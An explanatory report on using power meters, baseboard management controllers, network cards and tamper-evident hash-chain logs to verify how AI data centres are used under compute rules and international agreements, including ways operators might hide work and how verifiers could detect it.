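# Power monitors, baseboard management controllers and network cards as sensors for verifying how AI data centres are used

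## What the monitors must show and what they would be attached to

Developers train and run the largest AI models on thousands of specialised chips in data centres. Rules on this activity often depend on how much computing a developer uses and what it is for. For example, a United States executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). Proposals for international agreements would go further and limit or forbid some training. Such rules need a way to check what the chips are doing without relying on the operator's word. Some proposals would use sensors for this. Some of these sensors are meters that record how much electricity the chips draw. Others are parts already inside every server, such as its management controller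 and network card, altered to keep a trustworthy record of their own activity.

Most of these proposals share a framing found in Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*. The operator, the party that runs the data centre, declares what its chips are computing. The verifier, an outside party such as a regulator or another government, checks the declaration. Declared work is the computing that the operator says it is running, and hidden work is computing that it runs and leaves out. (Many papers call the operator the "prover", a term from computer security.)

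Because a declaration can be false or incomplete, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out four checks: that the declared work ran as described, that it obeys the rule, that the known data centres ran no other sizeable work, and that no large undeclared data centres exist. Power meters and server logs help mainly with the third check and give some help with the first. They are no use in a data centre that has not been found. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, treat the search for hidden sites as a separate problem, and expect it to be the first to become intractable as the amount of computing needed for a violation shrinks.

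One way to check for undeclared use is to account for every chip-hour. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a registry of what each chip did. The verifier checks the registry, then asks whether the unexplained chip-hours would be enough for a violation. A thousand chips supply 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the verifier can confirm 700,000 of them, the remainder equals about 28 chips working all month. This method can miss undeclared work that shares a chip with declared work, because every chip-hour would still have a plausible entry in the registry. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a case like this, where training used the capacity that the declared work left spare.

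### Four things a sensor might establish

At a minimum, a monitor can establish whether the hardware is on. This matters because one draft agreement that Koopmanschap and Barten discuss requires chips that the verifier cannot otherwise vouch for to stay switched off, with continuous checks that they do. A power meter suits this task because hardware that is on draws power even when idle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses illustrative values to model one board carrying an AI chip, with a fixed draw of 250 watts before any AI work begins and about 850 watts more at its peak.

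Establishing how much computation ran is harder, but a threshold such as 10²⁶ operations requires it. An A100, an older NVIDIA chip, has a theoretical peak of 312 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number formats common in training, so 10,000 of them running at that peak would need just over a year to cross the threshold. An electricity meter reading alone does not give the total, because the energy per operation varies with the number format, the values the chip multiplies, the voltage and where in memory the data sit. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) point out in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that the operator controls all of these and an outside meter measures none of them. A small number of operations that each use a lot of energy can therefore produce the same power trace as a large number that each use little.

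Some rules depend on the kind of work. An agreement might allow companies to serve existing models to customers but forbid training new ones. Rahman and Tajdari ask only whether a given chip is being used for training. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, sort work into training, inference and computing unrelated to AI. Even a correct label is not enough to detect an operator that declares one inference job and runs another, because both jobs get the same label.

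The hardest task is to show that the chips ran the declared work and nothing else. Kimpson records the current that the declared work draws on the operator's own chips, then flags any later period that departs from the recordings. A match shows only that two jobs have similar electrical behaviour. As Shavit notes, training a beneficial model and training a harmful one need the same hardware and may differ only in code and data. To confirm that a particular model produced a particular result, the verifier needs a further check, such as running part of the declared work again on hardware it trusts and comparing the results (re-execution). A power meter cannot confirm by itself that the declared computation took place, so the energy analysis by Kimpson and colleagues assumes that it did.

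### From the chip to the building's supply

A sensor could sit at several points between the chip and the cable that feeds the building. From the inside out, the main parts are these:

- The AI chip performs the arithmetic. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), with fast memory beside the processor that holds the model while it runs.
- The server is a single machine that houses several AI chips, often eight, together with ordinary processors, fans and power supplies.
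- The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer on the server's board. It reads temperatures, voltages and power, lets staff restart the machine from a distance, and keeps working when the main processors are off.
- The network card (NIC) connects a server, or a single chip within it, to the data-centre network.
- The rack is a cabinet of servers. Its power distribution equipment carries electricity to the servers' power supplies, which convert it to the low direct-current voltages that electronics need.
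- The building feeder is the cable that brings electricity to the whole site, so a meter there adds up all the racks and usually the cooling as well.

Koopmanschap and Barten equate a 10-megawatt facility with roughly 10,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, or about a kilowatt per chip. A monitor placed further from the chips combines the power use of more of them in a single reading, which makes individual chips harder to distinguish.

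Dedicated links directly connect the chips inside a server, or across a whole rack in newer designs, and carry far more data per second than the ordinary network. The ordinary network carries traffic between servers and racks through network cards and switches. A network card's log does not record data that stays on the internal links, so a job small enough to fit inside one server may leave little trace in it.

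### Why training and inference differ physically

A model consists largely of its weights, billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights on data, and inference runs the finished model to produce outputs. The two use the same chips and much of the same arithmetic, but training repeats a longer cycle:

1. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of data through the model and compare its predictions with the right answers.
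2. In the backward pass, they work back through the model to compute the gradient, which gives for each weight the effect of a small change on the error. Rahman and Tajdari put the cost at about twice that of the forward pass, so training takes about three times the arithmetic of a forward pass alone.
3. In a large run, different groups of chips process different data, so they exchange gradients and combine them before anything changes.
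4. In the optimiser update, the chips use the combined gradient to change the weights. Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory speed rather than arithmetic to limit this step, which makes it electrically quieter than the passes before it.

Large training runs repeat the cycle roughly once a second, a rate known as the iteration cadence. Power is high during the forward and backward passes and drops while the chips exchange gradients. No chip can begin the next cycle until the slowest has finished, so the power draw of thousands of chips rises and falls together. This matters for a distant meter because synchronised swings add in full, so the total for a hundred chips swings a hundred times as much as one chip's draw. Independent swings partly cancel. By the square-root rule that Kimpson and colleagues apply to inference, a hundred separate inference jobs of equal size would together fluctuate only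 about ten times as much as one.

Inference uses only the forward pass. It begins with prefill, a short burst of heavy arithmetic in which the chips process the user's prompt. The chips then generate the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, at lower power, in a phase called decode. Serving software adds and removes users' requests at every step, so the work does not follow the slow, regular cycle of a large training run.

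Training and inference also load the network differently. A gradient has one number for every weight, so at two bytes per number, the gradient for a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, while the text of a thousand-token answer takes up a few kilobytes. Scher and Thiergart see an opportunity for a physical limit based on this difference. A group of, say, 128 chips could communicate freely among themselves, but the group's outside connection would be restricted to a rate that is fast enough for text and too slow for gradients. It is uncertain how long such a limit would work, because researchers are developing training methods that exchange much less data. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, deliberately assume that training spread over many distant sites will become practical with little loss of efficiency.

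The boundary between training and inference is not always sharp either. An operator can process many batches before each update, which lengthens the cycle, or fine-tune an existing model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which shortens the update by training only a small set of added weights. It can also alternate training with real inference. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its own outputs, includes long stretches of ordinary text generation. Experimenters therefore need a rule for what counts as training. Kimpson, following Gargiulo and Kulp, labels a five-second recording as training only if it contains at least one complete optimiser update.

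### Independent measurement and self-report

Evidence about the chips can come from a device that the verifier controls or from one that belongs to the operator. In Kimpson's set-up, the verifier owns a current probe clamped around the GPU's supply cable. The operator chooses all the software on the GPU but cannot touch the probe, so the probe provides an independent measurement. A temperature or power figure that the chip, baseboard management controller or network card supplies about its own hardware is a self-report, usually called telemetry.

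Rahman and Tajdari collect nine telemetry readings a second from each GPU, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, without measurably slowing the work. However, Gargiulo and Kulp observe that the operator's software could supply figures that no sensor measured, or replay the readings from a permitted job while a hidden one runs. Rahman and Tajdari agree that, against an operator that owns the hardware, their method needs protections in the chips that stop anyone from switching off or altering the readings, or from feeding invented ones into the verifier's channel. Kimpson and colleagues say that the tamper-resistant circuits and verifiable monitoring firmware for this do not yet exist.

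Proposals to secure BMCs and network cards are meant to make self-reports hard to falsify. A secure log would expose later changes to the record, and attestation would let an outsider check which firmware the device runs. Neither would show that a reading was accurate when it was logged. If the operator has tampered with the power sensor on a server's board, even an uncompromised BMC will log the wrong number.

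Whether a device provides independent evidence depends on who controls it, and its position is a poor guide to that. A rack meter that the operator buys, installs and reads produces a self-report, even though it sits well away from the chips. A network tap, a separate device that copies or summarises the traffic in a cable, can give the verifier an independent view of much the same data that an altered network card would log.

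Independent sensors have drawbacks too. The verifier must get into the building, install the device and guard it, and a power meter measures only one quantity over time. Self-reports can provide much more detail. Shavit, for example, proposes firmware on the chip that occasionally stores a snapshot of the model's weights, which inspectors could later check against the declared training run. Even if the meter is trustworthy, the operator still controls everything behind it and can reschedule jobs, run other loads alongside them, or place batteries between the chips and the meter to smooth out swings in power draw.

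### Who might be hiding work

How much protection a sensor needs depends on the opponent. The weakest opponent Rahman and Tajdari consider is a cloud customer that rents chips and disguises training as something else. The customer controls its own programs but not the operating system, the software that divides the machine among customers, or the hardware. If the cloud company is honest and does the checking itself, forged telemetry is hardly a concern, and the customer can only alter the workload itself. But it could split a training run among several providers so that each hosts a part below the reporting threshold.

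An operator that owns the data centre and hides work from a regulator is in a much stronger position, since it controls all the software and can physically reach the machines. Shavit treats this party as a "covert adversary", one that breaks the rule only if it can still appear to comply. A monitor can deter such an operator without making cheating impossible, provided the risk of discovery is high enough. In their work on data-centre power, Kimpson and colleagues distinguish an operator that trains without caring whether the meter reveals it from one that knows the detector and its threshold and changes the training to evade it. Detecting the first kind of operator is little evidence that a monitor would detect the second.

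The most capable adversary a monitor might face is a state. Scher and Thiergart describe a hypothetical in which the United States and China check each other's compliance with a bilateral agreement. A government may control the building, the electricity supply and the inspectors' access. Shavit wants a monitoring system to withstand state hackers who attack hardware, software and the supply chain. Against a state, the verifier also has to consider whether the meter's manufacturer can be trusted.

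A state may also have honest reasons to resist monitoring. Harack and colleagues assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that an agreement may have to cover it. A sensitive probe can create a security risk for the party it monitors. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research that used the kind of physical signals such a probe measures to recover the designs and weights of neural networks.

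## Where in the data centre a monitor could sit

The weight snapshots in Shavit's proposal would come from the AI chip itself. No other position gives as much detail about what a chip is doing, but the verifier would have to trust a component that the operator owns and that a chip company designed mainly for speed. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current AI chips would hold up against a state, and note that hardware flaws usually cannot be fixed after manufacture. They calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They therefore also consider separate devices, which could be added to chips already in use and come from suppliers the verifier trusts.

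The arguments for placing a monitor in each location rest mainly on literature review and engineering judgement. Baker and colleagues reviewed published research, interviewed 18 specialists in fields such as hardware security and machine learning, and looked for ways to defeat each mechanism and for possible defences. Their report is a working paper and has not yet had formal peer review. Scher and Thiergart also drew on the literature and on discussions with experts. They give each mechanism a rough rating, and consider it highly feasible to develop specialised sensors for chips' power draw and network traffic within one to two years.

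Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that five years of serious effort could make it possible. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, including that better algorithms may quickly increase what a given amount of computing can achieve. One scheme they describe would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres and add a separate data centre, checked by all parties, to analyse confidential data.

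Studies like these can identify practical obstacles, such as a link that carries data too fast to record, but they cannot provide error rates. A high feasibility rating for a power sensor means that engineers could probably build it, but its readings might still fail to distinguish declared work from hidden work. Baker and colleagues list both the sensors and the models needed to interpret the readings as unsolved research problems.

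### Seven positions in one data centre

The table below compares seven positions for a monitor at a site with 100,000 GPUs in eight-GPU servers. It assumes four servers per rack, one network card per GPU, about a kilowatt of power per GPU, and 10-megawatt feeders. The device counts are calculated from those assumptions.

| Position | What it records | What it misses | Who controls it | Can it be added to existing servers? | Devices for 100,000 GPUs |
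|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | Power of one GPU | Which program ran; GPUs without a probe | The verifier, if it owns the probe | Yes, if the GPU has its own supply cable; otherwise the server may need redesigning | 100,000 |
| Server power supply | Combined power of eight GPUs, ordinary processors and fans | How the power divides among the GPUs | The verifier, if it installs its own meter | Yes, outside the server case | 12,500 |
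| Baseboard management controller | The server's own power and temperature readings | Errors in the sensors it reads | The operator, unless others secure it | Already there, but needs new firmware or a replacement part | 12,500 |
| Network card | Traffic entering and leaving a server or GPU | Traffic on the links inside the server | The operator, unless others secure it | Already there, but needs new firmware or a replacement part | 100,000 |
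| Rack meter | Combined power of 32 GPUs and the rest of the rack | Which server is drawing the power | Whoever installs and guards it | Yes | 3,125 |
| Building feeder | Combined power of about 10,000 GPUs, often with cooling | Small jobs; power from other sources | Whoever installs and guards it | Yes | 10 |
| Utility meter | Everything the site draws from the grid | On-site generation; what the power is for | The electricity company | Already there | 1 |

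Most of these counts depend on the layout. With one network card per server, there would be 12,500 cards to secure. If each rack has two separate supplies, so that it keeps running when one fails, the verifier needs 6,250 rack meters, because a meter on one supply would miss the power drawn from the other. A large site may also have more than one grid connection.

Moving the monitor outward cuts the number of devices from 100,000 to one, but makes each server a smaller share of the measured load. A server drawing 8 kilowatts accounts for a quarter of its rack's load, less than a thousandth of the load on a 10-megawatt feeder, and less than a ten-thousandth of the site's load. A hidden job on one server might be easy to detect at the rack meter but impossible to detect at the utility meter.

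Baker and colleagues think the verifier may need a sensor or network tap on every data-centre AI chip to keep margins of error small, which would mean making and installing millions of devices. They cite a forecast that NVIDIA would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024 alone. They suggest that one sensor per rack could be enough if the parties accept larger margins.

### Inside the server

A probe on the power supply to each AI chip gives the cleanest power reading. Baker and colleagues point out that the verifier then needs to know only how efficiently the chip turns energy into operations. If a meter also covers ordinary processors, the chips that link GPUs, or cooling equipment, the verifier has to estimate and subtract their power use, and each estimate adds error.

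Installation is harder, because a clamp needs a cable to go around and some chips take their current through the board instead. Baker and colleagues expect that measuring individual chips precisely may require a new part between each chip and its power supply, which would mean changing the server's design. A meter outside the case, on the equipment that delivers electricity to the server, avoids this redesign. But it measures the combined power of eight GPUs, the fans and the CPUs, so a change in the reading could come from any of them.

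A verifier that used the baseboard management controller (BMC) would be securing an existing device rather than adding one, but the operator owns that device. Scher and Thiergart describe a purpose-built alternative, from a family of designs called Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG). A secure processor would sit next to a GPU, or inside the same server, within an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. All parties would have to trust both the processor and the enclosure. From there, the processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared work, which could reveal much more than power readings. Scher and Thiergart think one version could be ready to fit to existing chips in under two years, although they estimate two to five years for FlexHEG mechanisms in general.

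Network monitoring involves a similar trade-off between detail and ease of installation. Baker and colleagues consider taps on two sets of links:

- The links between a chip and its memory, or between neighbouring chips, carry terabytes per second. The designs are often proprietary, and the memory comes in the same package as the chip. A tap here would record the most, but someone would have to modify or replace some of the most advanced parts of the machine.
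- Network cards, the cables between servers, and switches carry on the order of 100 gigabytes per second. Their specifications are more open and their parts easier to swap. However, a tap here would miss everything that stays inside a server.

Even at 100 gigabytes per second, a full recording would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so any monitor at this position, whether a separate tap or an altered network card, would have to keep a sample or a summary. If the traffic is encrypted, the verifier learns little from its contents unless the operator shares the keys with the equipment that analyses it. For these reasons, Baker and colleagues suggest that taps further from the chip may work better as a supplement to re-execution than as a guarantee on their own.

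### At the rack and the building's supply

Rack meters are the middle option. In the example, each meter would cover 32 GPUs, few enough for a change in one server to show up in its readings. The verifier could install the meters without opening a server, and the site would need about a thirtieth as many devices as with a probe on every GPU. If the operator already has a meter in the rack, the verifier would need to secure it or fit another.

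Baker and colleagues expect that a few standard electricity meters could measure the power draw of a whole data centre. That total includes any unrelated computing in the building, as well as cooling, which varies with the weather and the chips' workload.

A very large training run can still stand out in such a total. Scher and Thiergart cite Meta's account of training Llama 3.1 405B, its largest language model at the time, in which the data centre's power use changed suddenly by tens of megawatts as large numbers of chips started or stopped together. Meta was not trying to hide the run, however, and Scher and Thiergart think an operator could disguise such changes with a small loss of performance, for example by adding servers to the job gradually. Detecting the once-a-second rhythm of training as well would require far more frequent meter readings than billing does.

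A building meter is better suited to confirming that the chips are off. Scher and Thiergart rate this as feasible in less than a year, using the site's power draw and knowledge of any on-site generators, or possibly thermal images. This check works best if the building contains only AI chips. If the building also houses computers for a hospital or a bank, cutting all the power would disrupt those services, and leaving some on would make the reading harder to interpret.

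### What the electricity company's records can show

Unlike most other monitors, a utility meter can help find a hidden data centre, because the electricity company has already installed it. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements or ways to verify them, and found that five included some form of power monitoring to look for hidden facilities. An analyst would search billing records for a large load that barely changes between day and night, unlike the load of most commercial buildings.

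A steady 10-megawatt draw is easy to notice, but Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that it does not by itself show that a site is running AI. They cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above that size, which is probably too low because it misses many company-owned and Chinese sites. The United States also has 137 identified cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, or about 75 megawatts each on average. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospital campuses also run around the clock.

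Smaller AI sites are even harder to tell apart from other electricity customers. A 1-megawatt site resembles a large hotel, a cold-storage warehouse or a supermarket with a lot of refrigeration. A 100-kilowatt site, enough for about 100 H100s, could pass for any of millions of American commercial customers.

Power records can still help narrow a search when combined with other evidence. A 10-megawatt AI facility can fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it needs large cooling equipment. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A small building with a row of cooling towers and a steady 10-megawatt load would therefore be worth inspecting. But this method depends on the electricity company handing over its records, and a state hiding a facility could tell it not to.

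At a declared site, the same meter puts a rough upper limit on how much hardware could be running. If an operator declares 50,000 H100s and the site draws 100 megawatts month after month, either something else is using a great deal of power or the declaration is wrong. A power draw that matches the declaration would be much weaker evidence that the declaration is right.

### Comparing measured use with declared work

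To find hidden work on declared chips, Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting, in which the verifier checks the declared work against a total taken from sensor readings. Hidden work that runs alongside declared jobs should make those jobs take longer than they need to, raise the chips' power draw above what the jobs require, or change the pattern of power draw from the expected one. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to compare the readings with the declared work.

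The simplest is to count the hours during which chips were active and ask how many of those hours the declared work needed. Meters on the power equipment for each server or rack could supply the count, provided that they take readings often, or at random times, so that the operator cannot prepare for them. The verifier then calculates:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

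Utilisation here is the share of a chip's theoretical peak performance that goes into operations the declared model needs. It is usually well below 100% because chips wait for data and for each other. Baker and colleagues report that large training runs commonly reach about 50%, but that utilisation can range from under 1% to about 90% depending on the work, the hardware and the software.

Suppose each of the 100,000 GPUs in the example has a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Together they supply 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The operator declares a training run of 10²⁶ operations, and re-execution of randomly chosen segments supports the declaration. If the verifier assumes 40% utilisation, the run would have used 69.4 million chip-hours, leaving 2.6 million unaccounted for. At 50% utilisation, it would have used only 55.6 million, leaving 16.4 million unaccounted for, which is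 the monthly supply of about 22,800 GPUs.

The result therefore depends heavily on the utilisation estimate. If the estimate is too low, an operator with unusually efficient software can finish its declared work early and use the spare hours for hidden work. If it is too high, an honest operator with less efficient software cannot account for all its chips' time. Baker and colleagues favour a high estimate, based on what a skilled operator could achieve in practice. They suggest that the verifier could help honest operators reach it, perhaps in return for payment. Between rival states, that would mean giving technical help to a competitor. Some honest operators may also deliberately run chips below full efficiency to answer users faster.

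### Working from energy or from patterns

The second method estimates the number of operations from power. The verifier multiplies the energy a chip used in each short period by the number of operations the chip can do per unit of energy, then adds up the results. Since the energy per operation varies, the verifier would also need other measurements, such as the chip's temperature. The time of day can matter too. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's report that its Llama 3 training speed varied by 1–2% over the day. At a site with 100,000 GPUs, a 1% change equals the output of 1,000 GPUs.

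Repeated operations create another gap. During training, chips often calculate a result twice to save memory. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, an operator declares a run of 10²⁵ operations while its chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵. The verifier has to decide whether the extra operations were repetition or hidden work. Baker and colleagues would limit how much repetition the operator may claim. The strictest limit would allow none, which would make training considerably less efficient. Inference normally involves no such repetition, so the method suits it better.

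Baker and colleagues also describe a subtler problem, in which an operator hides work even though each declaration fits its server's power reading. Suppose the reading from one server could mean 100 units of job A or 200 units of job B, and the reading from a second could mean 200 units of A or 100 of B. The operator declares 100 units of A on the first and 100 of B on the second. But it ran 200 units of B on the first and 200 of A on the second, so half the work is hidden. Baker and colleagues propose rejecting a combination of declarations if the same servers could have done more of both jobs by swapping them.

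In the third method, the verifier counts a chip-hour as explained only if the pattern of power readings, and perhaps of network traffic, looks like that of the declared job. It could learn the expected pattern by running the job on its own hardware or by modelling it. Scher and Thiergart would instead record permitted work on the operator's own chips, as Kimpson does, but with an inspector reviewing the code at the same time. The inspector would have to be sure that the reviewed code was the code running, and would have to repeat the review after each major software change. Baker and colleagues leave open whether an operator could fit a declared job into fewer chip-hours while preserving its pattern, which would free the remaining time for hidden work.

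All three methods also depend on honest figures for the declared work. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to inflate them:

- An operator could run a job once and declare it several times. The verifier can look for near-duplicates and limit how many it accepts.
- It could submit code containing calculations that serve no purpose and that its own chips never performed. Baker and colleagues consider this the hardest trick to counter, because the verifier has to recognise useless calculations in unfamiliar code.
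- It could declare inference whose answers it can predict cheaply without running the full model. The verifier can ask for intermediate results as well as final answers.

Compute accounting will probably always leave some chip-hours unexplained. Baker and colleagues say that off-chip monitoring suits agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared use, but a 5% margin on 100,000 GPUs would let 5,000 of them run undetected all year. They define large-scale use as thousands of high-end chips running for several months, so such a margin could hide the kind of activity they want to detect.

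### Power that goes around the meter

A power meter measures only the electricity that passes through it, so it would miss any chips that an operator powers from another source. Baker and colleagues mention hidden cables and unmetered backup generators. Koopmanschap and Barten consider off-grid generation relatively straightforward for a site of any size. They add that policies encouraging data centres to bring their own power could make a private generator look normal. A battery that charges through the meter is less useful for hiding consumption, because the meter still records the energy, only at a different time.

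One response is to have inspectors look for extra cables and generators, and to use cameras and tamper-evident packaging to make later changes easier to detect. Baker and colleagues also point out that International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear facilities during construction to check them against the declared design. Similar visits to a data centre could reveal hidden rooms, but this wouldn't be possible for data centres that are already built.

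The verifier can also check the meter against the heat the site gives off, because nearly all the electricity that chips use ends up as heat. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing metered power with the cooling equipment, the electrical equipment and the heat emissions. The comparison is most useful when the hidden load is large relative to the site. At a site with 100 megawatts of declared load, a generator feeding 5,000 hidden GPUs would add about 5% to the heat, which an estimate based on cooling equipment might not be accurate enough to detect.

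The meter's position determines what the inspectors have to search. With a single meter on the building feeder, they must rule out a second power supply anywhere on the site. If every chip has its own meter, an operator would have to alter the server to power a monitored chip from another supply, and inspectors can check for that more easily. But chip meters don't measure unregistered chips in another room, so the verifier also needs a complete count of the chips.

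Metering both the racks and the feeder would cover some of these gaps. The rack readings, plus cooling and electrical losses, should add up to the feeder reading. If the feeder reading is higher than that sum, there may be unmetered equipment in the building, and if it is lower, some racks may be getting power from another source. A generator connected directly to unregistered chips would change neither reading, so the verifier would have to find it by its heat or by searching the site.

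## How a device can keep a log its operator cannot rewrite

The operator normally owns the storage that holds its devices' records. An operator that ran hidden work overnight could delete that night's readings or replace them with readings from a quiet night. Existing rules offer little defence against this. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on developers to report their own computing figures and had no independent technical way to check them.

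Cryptography can make it detectable that an operator has deleted a file, though it can't prevent the deletion. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to do this that takes little computation and works on a machine that an attacker might later take over. The attacker could not read the entries written before the takeover, or change or destroy them without leaving evidence. A data centre monitor could build its log in a similar way.

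### From a reading to a signed record

The device would repeat these steps:

1. It takes a reading from its sensor, such as the server's power draw.
2. It adds the time and a counter that goes up by one with each record.
3. It combines the new record with the hash of the previous one and computes a new hash. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, 32 bytes long in the widely used SHA-256 standard, and changing a single digit of the data produces a completely different one.
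4. At intervals, perhaps once a minute, it signs the latest hash with a private key held in protected hardware. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but producing one requires the private key.
5. It sends the signed hash and the counter to the verifier. The readings can go with them or stay on site.

Each hash therefore depends on every earlier record, which is why engineers call the result a hash chain:

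hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ tᵢ ‖ xᵢ)

Here H is the hash function, i the counter, tᵢ the time and xᵢ the reading. The symbol ‖ means that the device joins the items end to end.

A toy version with two-digit hashes shows how the chain exposes a deletion. Each hash is the last two digits of the sum of the counter, the reading in kilowatts and 7 times the previous hash. The chain starts at 50, and the records omit the time. The server idles at 2 kilowatts in every record except the third, when it runs a hidden job.

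| Counter | Reading (kW) | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7 × 50 + 1 + 2 = 353 | 53 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 × 53 + 2 + 2 = 375 | 75 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 × 75 + 3 + 8 = 536 | 36 |
| 4 | 2 | 7 × 36 + 4 + 2 = 258 | 58 |

The device signs the final hash, 58, and sends it to the verifier with the record count, four. Suppose the operator then deletes the third record and renumbers the fourth to close the gap. When the verifier recalculates the chain, it finds only three records, and the last step is 7 × 75 + 3 + 2 = 530, which makes the final hash 30 instead of 58. The verifier would also detect a change to the third record from 8 to 2, because the final hash would then be 16.

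With hashes this short, the operator could cheat by changing the 8 to a 2 and the last reading to 44, which brings the chain back to 58. A real hash function makes such a substitute impractical to find. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, estimate that finding an input that matches a given n-bit hash takes about 2ⁿ attempts. SHA-256 produces 256-bit hashes, so the search would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, far more than any computer could make.

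### Why the verifier must hold part of the log

A hash chain alone does not reveal whether someone has deleted its latest records. The first two records in the example form a valid chain by themselves, ending in 75. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes software for screening genetic designs, explains that a checker cannot tell a shortened log from one that was always short unless the checker has kept the latest hash and the number of entries somewhere else. Someone who controls both the log and the checking can also rewrite the records from any point and recalculate every later hash.

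Commercial logging services often have this weakness. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) gives the example of Amazon's CloudTrail, which protects cloud logs with hashes but requires customers to trust Amazon, so it is little help in a dispute with Amazon. In a data centre, the verifier should receive each signed hash soon after the device produces it. This takes little data. A message containing a hash, a signature, a counter and a time is about 112 bytes, which comes to 161 kilobytes a day at one message a minute. The 12,500 servers in the earlier example would together send about 2 gigabytes a day.

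A log can be designed so that an attacker who steals the device's key can forge new records but cannot alter earlier ones undetected. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, as *EmLog* (2017) and *Accountability of Things* (2023) describe it, the device and the verifier start with a shared secret key. The device uses the key to compute an authentication code for a record, then overwrites the key with a new one derived from it. Someone who breaks in at record 5,000 gets the current key but cannot work backwards to the one for record 4,999.

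Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, built a fast logging system on this principle. They assume that the attacker cannot read the device's secrets before taking over the machine. This assumption is reasonable when the attacker is a hacker breaking into a company's server, but a data centre's operator has physical access to the device from the day it is installed. The hardware therefore has to protect the secret from that day, because changing it regularly is not enough.

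Shared secrets cause a further problem between rival states, because the verifier could use the secret to forge the device's records. A signature avoids this because the verifier holds only the public key. The choice of signature scheme still matters. *EmLog* reports that another researcher broke several published schemes for secure logs, recovering their secret keys and forging entries.

### Trusting the firmware and the key

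A valid signature on the log would mean little if the operator had replaced the device's firmware, the low-level software that runs it, with a version that invents readings. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) describes the usual protection, secure boot. The manufacturer signs the approved firmware and stores its public key in read-only memory on the device. At start-up, the device checks the firmware's signature and does not run anything that fails the check.

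The checking starts with the root of trust, a small piece of hardware or firmware, often code fixed permanently in the chip, that everyone must assume is sound. It checks the first program, which checks the next, and so on. Fixing a flaw in a root that nobody can change may require replacing the device, so designers try to keep the root very small.

Secure boot accepts any firmware the manufacturer has signed, including old versions with known flaws. In *Part II*, a technical report on the FlexHEG designs, Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe rollback protection, in which the device refuses firmware older than a version number stored in its secure memory. This would matter for baseboard management controllers, whose firmware has had serious flaws.

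The verifier also needs to know which firmware version the device is running. In attestation, the device hashes each piece of software as it starts, stores the hashes in protected memory and signs them on request. The verifier compares them with the hashes of firmware it has already reviewed. Ruiloba Portilla points out that attestation, unlike secure boot, requires the device to hold a secret, its private key. Anyone who extracts that key can forge convincing reports about which firmware the device is running.

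An operator who has the machine on a workbench can attack either protection. Petrie and Aarne describe disturbing the chip's voltage at the moment of the signature check, which can make a false signature pass. Repeating the check makes this harder. To protect the key, they suggest deriving it from tiny physical differences in a conductive mesh built into the enclosure, so that cutting the mesh would destroy the key. But the device must reconstruct the key to use it, and an attacker who could probe the wiring at that moment might read the key.

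### Time, gaps and broken devices

False timestamps would let an operator present a log from a quiet night last month as tonight's. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo on the same designs, therefore proposes protecting the clock with tamper sensors. It also calls for an independent power source, such as a battery, so that the protections keep working if someone cuts the outside supply.

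The verifier can also check the time without relying on the device's clock. Philippe and colleagues include a random number from an outside party in each declaration, which proves that the state produced the declaration after receiving the number. Suppose the verifier sends a new random number at 12:00 and by 12:01 receives a signed hash that includes it. The device must have produced the hash within that minute. At ten readings a second, the counter should have gone up by 600, or by only 594 if the operator has slowed the clock by 1%.

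Some records will go missing for innocent reasons. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's report of 466 interruptions in 54 days (nearly nine a day) while training Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s. Hardware problems caused most of the unexpected ones. Devices that monitor the servers will fail too. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each device should send a frequent "all OK" signal, and that inspectors should investigate any device that stops sending it.

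An agreement would need to treat different kinds of silence differently:

- If the network fails but the device keeps running, it can deliver its records later. The counter and the chain should continue without a break.
- If the device loses power or breaks, there are no records to recover. The verifier could count the missing time as full use of the server unless other evidence shows that the server was off. Ten silent hours on an eight-GPU server would then add 80 chip-hours to the unexplained total.
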